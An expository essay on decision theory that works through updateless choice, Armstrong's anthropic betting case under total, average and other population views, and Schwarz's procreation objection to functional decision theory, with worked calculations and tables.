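The sum still includes worlds that the input seems to rule out. Such a world can affect the choice only if something in it depends on the output; otherwise it adds the same amount to every option. An updateless chooser therefore pays the predictor $1,000 when asked after heads, because the predictor would have rewarded it after tails for being willing to pay. In simpler problems the method gives the same results as ordinary updating. In one of Wei Dai's examples, an AI predicts the colour of each ball drawn from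 an urn that starts with five red and five white, and its best probability for red is always the proportion of red balls among those left.

*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) describes a later version of the theory, in which the chooser evaluates every policy, meaning every mapping from inputs to outputs, before looking at its input. It then applies the best policy to that input. This helps copies with different inputs to coordinate. Suppose one copy sees the number 1 and another sees the number 2, and both benefit only if they press buttons of different colours. Neither number is a reason to choose a particular colour, but the policy "red for 1, blue for 2" solves the problem if both copies break ties between equally good policies in the same way.

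An updateless chooser sets aside even the evidence that it exists, so it needs a ranking that includes histories in which it never exists. Updateless choice doesn't provide that ranking, so the chooser has to get it from a population rule or from its own preferences.

### One chooser or two

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) discusses a machine that tosses a fair coin and creates one chooser if it lands heads, or two in separate but identical rooms if it lands tails. Each chooser can buy a ticket that costs *x* and pays 1 if the coin landed tails. The choosers are identical, so either all of them buy or none do. Money and welfare are interchangeable here.

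Suppose we judge the policy of buying before the toss. After heads, one chooser loses *x*. After tails, two choosers gain 1 − *x* each. If we add up their welfare, the expected gain is

½(−*x*) + ½ × 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − 3*x*/2,

which is positive if the price is below 2/3. If we average their welfare, the expected gain is

½(−*x*) + ½(1 − *x*) = ½ − *x*,

which is positive only if the price is below 1/2.

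The critical-level view gives the same limit as the total view, because buying tickets doesn't affect how many people exist, so the deductions cancel. The average view's limit depends on who else exists, as the Egyptology objection would suggest. It rises to 4/7 with one bystander whom the bet doesn't affect, and to about 0.65 with ten.

A presentist judging the policy before the toss would be indifferent between all prices, even a price of 10, because none of the created choosers exists yet. Thomas's way of counting avoids this because, for each way the coin might land, the same choosers exist whether the policy is to buy or to refuse, so they all count. Adding up their gains again gives a limit of 2/3.

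Armstrong assumes that a chooser can commit itself to a later decision if it will remember the commitment and still have the same preferences. He also assumes that a problem's origin doesn't matter if the agents, choices, consequences and probabilities are the same. The created choosers should therefore act as if they were copies of an earlier chooser who had made the commitment, even if no such chooser existed.

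He also considers selfish choosers. Suppose the two possible choosers are Beauty and Snow White, and after heads the machine is equally likely to create either. The table shows how Beauty values the policy of buying in each history.

| What Beauty cares about | Heads, Beauty exists | Heads, Snow White exists | Tails, both exist | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | −*x* | −*x* | 2 − 2*x* | 2/3 |
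| Average welfare | −*x* | −*x* | 1 − *x* | 1/2 |
| Beauty alone | −*x* | 0 | 1 − *x* | 2/3 |
| Herself after tails, and whoever exists after heads | −*x* | −*x* | 1 − *x* | 1/2 |

The two selfish versions of Beauty disagree only about the history in which she doesn't exist.

Someone's bets can also make their population rule look like a belief about the future. Suppose that one event would ensure humanity's survival, so that 100 people would live instead of 10, and that a second event is unrelated to survival. Each event has a probability of one half. A ticket worth one unit of welfare if the first event occurs raises expected average welfare by 0.005, while the same ticket on the second event raises it by 0.0275. Someone who holds the average view will prefer the second ticket because a given gain raises the average more when fewer people exist, but they may seem to be predicting extinction.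 On the total view, the two tickets are equally good.

### Why a created chooser may pay more

Now suppose that a created chooser updates on the fact that it exists. It could be in one of three positions: the only chooser after heads, or either of the two after tails. If it considers these equally likely, it gives tails a probability of 2/3. If it also credits itself with both purchases after tails, because its copy will decide as it does, its expected gain is

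⅓(−*x*) + ⅔ × 2(1 − *x*) = 4/3 − 5*x*/3.

Each created chooser expects to gain from buying if the price is below 4/5. At a price of 0.75, each one buys and expects a gain of about 0.08, although the same policy had an expected value of −0.125 before the toss.

The conflict arises because this reasoning counts the second chooser twice, first by making tails more probable and then by doubling the payoff.

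| Probability of tails | Purchases the chooser credits to itself | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Its own | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | Both, added up | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | Its own | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | Both, added up | 4/5 |

On the total view, a chooser can match the best policy by counting the second chooser either in the probability or in the payoff. On the average view, a chooser that gives tails a probability of 2/3 will pay too much even if it doesn't double the payoff.

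A fixed ranking of histories was supposed to prevent reversals like this one, but the proof assumed that the chooser's probabilities on reaching a choice would match those it had assigned in advance. Here someone receives an offer however the coin lands, so ordinary conditionalisation on that fact leaves the probability of tails at one half. The proof also assumed that changing a plan at one choice point would change what happens only once on that branch, but here the same decision occurs twice after tails.

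The reversal can lead to a sure loss. Suppose a founder who holds the total view can bet before the toss, winning 0.65 on heads and losing 0.60 on tails. The bet is favourable, so she takes it. The choosers then buy tickets at 0.75. The combined result is 0.65 − 0.75 = −0.10 after heads and −0.60 + 0.50 = −0.10 after tails. Foreseeing this gives her no reason to refuse the bet, because without it the expected loss would be 0.125. To avoid the loss, she has to stop the choosers from buying.

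*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends a chooser who counts both the changed probability and the linked decisions. EDT, or evidential decision theory, judges an act by what one should expect on learning that one had performed it. The paper finds no principled objection to this chooser, who may accept bets that together lose for certain and yet consistently want, before the evidence comes in, to commit to refusing them. It adds that this conflict arises only for choosers who combine anthropic updating with EDT and also care about others in the same position, and that the conflict is no reason to form different beliefs.

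This may be a good defence of the chooser's beliefs, but a founder who could write the choosers' procedure would still not let them pay 4/5.

### A father who faced the same choice

In Armstrong's case the coin determines how many choosers exist, whereas in a case devised by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, the decision procedure may determine whether the chooser exists. Schwarz presented this case as an objection to functional decision theory, a close relative of timeless decision theory.

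Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, treat a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. Two calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other, because they compute the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the calculators' behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function. A functional chooser asks which output of its own function would lead to the best result. It imagines the output being different, changes everything that depends on it, and keeps everything else fixed. In symbols, it chooses the *a* that maximises

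E[V | do(F(*x*) = *a*)],

where F(*x*) is the output of its function when it has observed *x*, V is the value of the result, and "do" means setting the output to *a* and recalculating whatever depends on it. A causal decision theorist would set the physical act instead. The preferred version of the theory chooses a whole policy, as McAllister's version of updateless choice does.

Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, imagines a man deciding whether to have a child. The objection has these premises:

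1. Having a child would make the man's life miserable.
2. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed functional decision theory.
3. If the theory's answer were not to have a child, there is a significant chance that his father would have had none, and the man would not exist.
4. The man highly values existing, even miserably.
5. A functional chooser gives whichever answer would make things go best if its function gave that answer.

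It follows that the man should have the child. Yet having a child can't affect whether he himself was born. A causal decision theorist in the same position would remain childless and have a much better life.

A miserable life, in this case, can still have positive welfare. Suppose the man's welfare would be 10 with a child and 50 without one, and he counts never existing as zero. Let *q* be the probability that he would never have existed if the procedure's answer had been to remain childless. Remaining childless is then worth 50(1 − *q*) to him, while having a child is worth 10, so he should have the child if *q* is above 0.8.

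### How close are the two decisions?

One commenter on Schwarz's post pointed out that the father's existence did not depend on his decision in the way the son's does. If the father cared only about himself, he should have compared 50 with 10 and remained childless. The son's existence then suggests that his father either faced a different choice or didn't follow the theory. Either way, their decisions are no longer linked, and the son can remain childless.

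Armstrong offers a test that supports this reply. He calls a link between two agents' decisions self-confirming if believing in it leads them to decide in a way that makes it true. Suppose father and son both believe they will decide alike. The father will choose to remain childless, because 50 is better than 10. The son will choose to have a child, because otherwise he would never have existed. Their belief leads them to decide differently, so it is false.

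Schwarz answered that the man has reason to believe only that his father faced the same choice. He wanted to see functional decision theory properly applied to the case, since its rivals can handle the case without paradox. But the theory is hard to apply exactly, because supposing that a procedure outputs something other than what it does means supposing a mathematical falsehood, and in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood. Schwarz also asked whether changing the theory's answer to one problem would change its answer to a slightly different one. Yudkowsky and Soares regard working out such dependencies as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Until someone solves it, the third premise is an assumption about the father and son and doesn't follow from the theory.

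One can repair the case by supposing that the father's existence depended on his own father's choice, and so on back through the family. Another commenter objected that the line must start somewhere, and that a first ancestor whose existence wasn't at stake would have remained childless. This objection assumes that the first ancestor knows he is the first. If he has the same evidence as his descendants, the procedure must give them all the same answer.

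Suppose there are two such choosers, a father and a son, and neither can tell which one he is. Each has 10 if he has a child and 50 if he doesn't. The son's child would have 35 and never face the choice. The procedure is used to choose between two policies, having a child and not having one.

| Whose welfare counts | Always have a child | Never have a child | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The son's alone | 10 | 0 | Have a child |
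| Total view | 55 | 50 | Have a child |
| Critical-level view, with α = 5 | 40 | 45 | Remain childless |
| All-time average | 18.3 | 50 | Remain childless |
| Necessitarianism (the father) | 10 | 50 | Remain childless |
| Actualism, if they have children | 55 | 50 | Have a child |
| Actualism, if the father remains childless | 10 | 50 | Remain childless |

Schwarz's argument uses the first row. Someone who holds the total view reaches the same verdict for a different reason, because the son's existence is only part of what the policy produces. Under actualism, whichever policy the chooser follows is right.

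A presentist son who knows that he is the son, and still believes that his decision matches his father's, gives a stranger answer, which depends on whether his father is alive. If his father has died, he counts only himself and has the child, since his own welfare would be 10 if both had children and zero if neither did. If his father is still alive, he counts them both and remains childless, since their combined welfare would be 20 if both had children and 50 if neither did.

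### Is existing worth anything to him?

The fourth premise compares a life with never having lived, a comparison Bader considers senseless. A man who agreed with Bader might compare only the histories in which he exists. He would then remain childless no matter how closely his decision matched his father's, because 50 is more than 10.

But Schwarz stipulates that the man values existing. If Spencer is right that living people can have preferences about histories in which they were never born, the man can want to exist without believing that never existing would have been bad for him.

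This preference gives weight to the man's own existence, though neutrality gives no weight to anyone's. If he accepted neutrality and chose for everyone affected, his absence from a history would not count against it. The two-chooser policy would then depend on the father, who is better off childless. If having a child would push the man's welfare below zero, he would have no reason to secure his own existence and should remain childless whatever *q* is.

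### Acting for what is already certain

The man knows that he exists, so it may seem pointless for him to give up anything to make his existence more likely. Yudkowsky and Soares face the same objection in a case with two transparent boxes. One contains $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the other only if she predicted that the chooser would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Under functional decision theory, a chooser who sees the million should still leave the $1,000.

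They argue that anyone warned in advance would want to commit to leaving the $1,000, and that it should be rational to act as if one had made the commitment. They also argue that people who predictably leave it will almost always find the million. Schwarz replies that once the million is visible, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. He says of a similar case that someone already being blackmailed can no longer choose not to be. By the same reasoning, the man can no longer choose whether he was born.

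*Defending Functional Decision Theory* argues that an agent is wrong to treat a prediction as fixed when the predictor has run a model of the agent's decision procedure, because the model's output will match whatever the agent decides. If the father really did run the son's procedure on the same problem, the same argument could apply to the father's decision.

The two sides also disagree about what it means for a decision theory to do well. Schwarz prefers to compare how people do across a wide range of problems, however those problems came about, and he sees no meaningful statistical sense in which functional choosers do better in the father's case. One commenter objected that the comparison is unfair, because staying childless gives a causal chooser a good life but may mean that a functional chooser never exists. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision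 Theory* answers more generally that if the world is rigged against rational people, being rational sometimes won't benefit them.

This disagreement partly depends on how one counts people. Suppose there are 100 fathers, and *q* is 0.9. If the procedure's answer is to remain childless, only ten sons exist, with 50 each. If its answer is to have a child, all 100 sons exist, with 10 each. Remaining childless gives the higher average among sons who exist, by 50 to 10, but having a child gives the higher total, by 1,000 to 500. Having a child therefore does better in a statistical sense, but only if one counts the sons who never exist as zeros. If the total includes the fathers, remaining childless does better, by 5,100 to 2,000. If it also includes the grandchildren, with 35 each, having a child does better, by 5,500 to 5,100.

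Schwarz suggests that a designer could build causal choosers who care about others instead of functional choosers. Suppose the father and son each know which one they are, and each holds the total view. The father expects his son to remain childless and have 50, so he has a child, because 10 + 50 is more than 50. The son remains childless, because that gives 50, while having a child would give 10 + 35. Their combined welfare is 60, which is more than either policy gives when both must act alike. An updateless chooser who holds the total view would choose the same plan, since it can give the father and son different instructions once their evidence differs.
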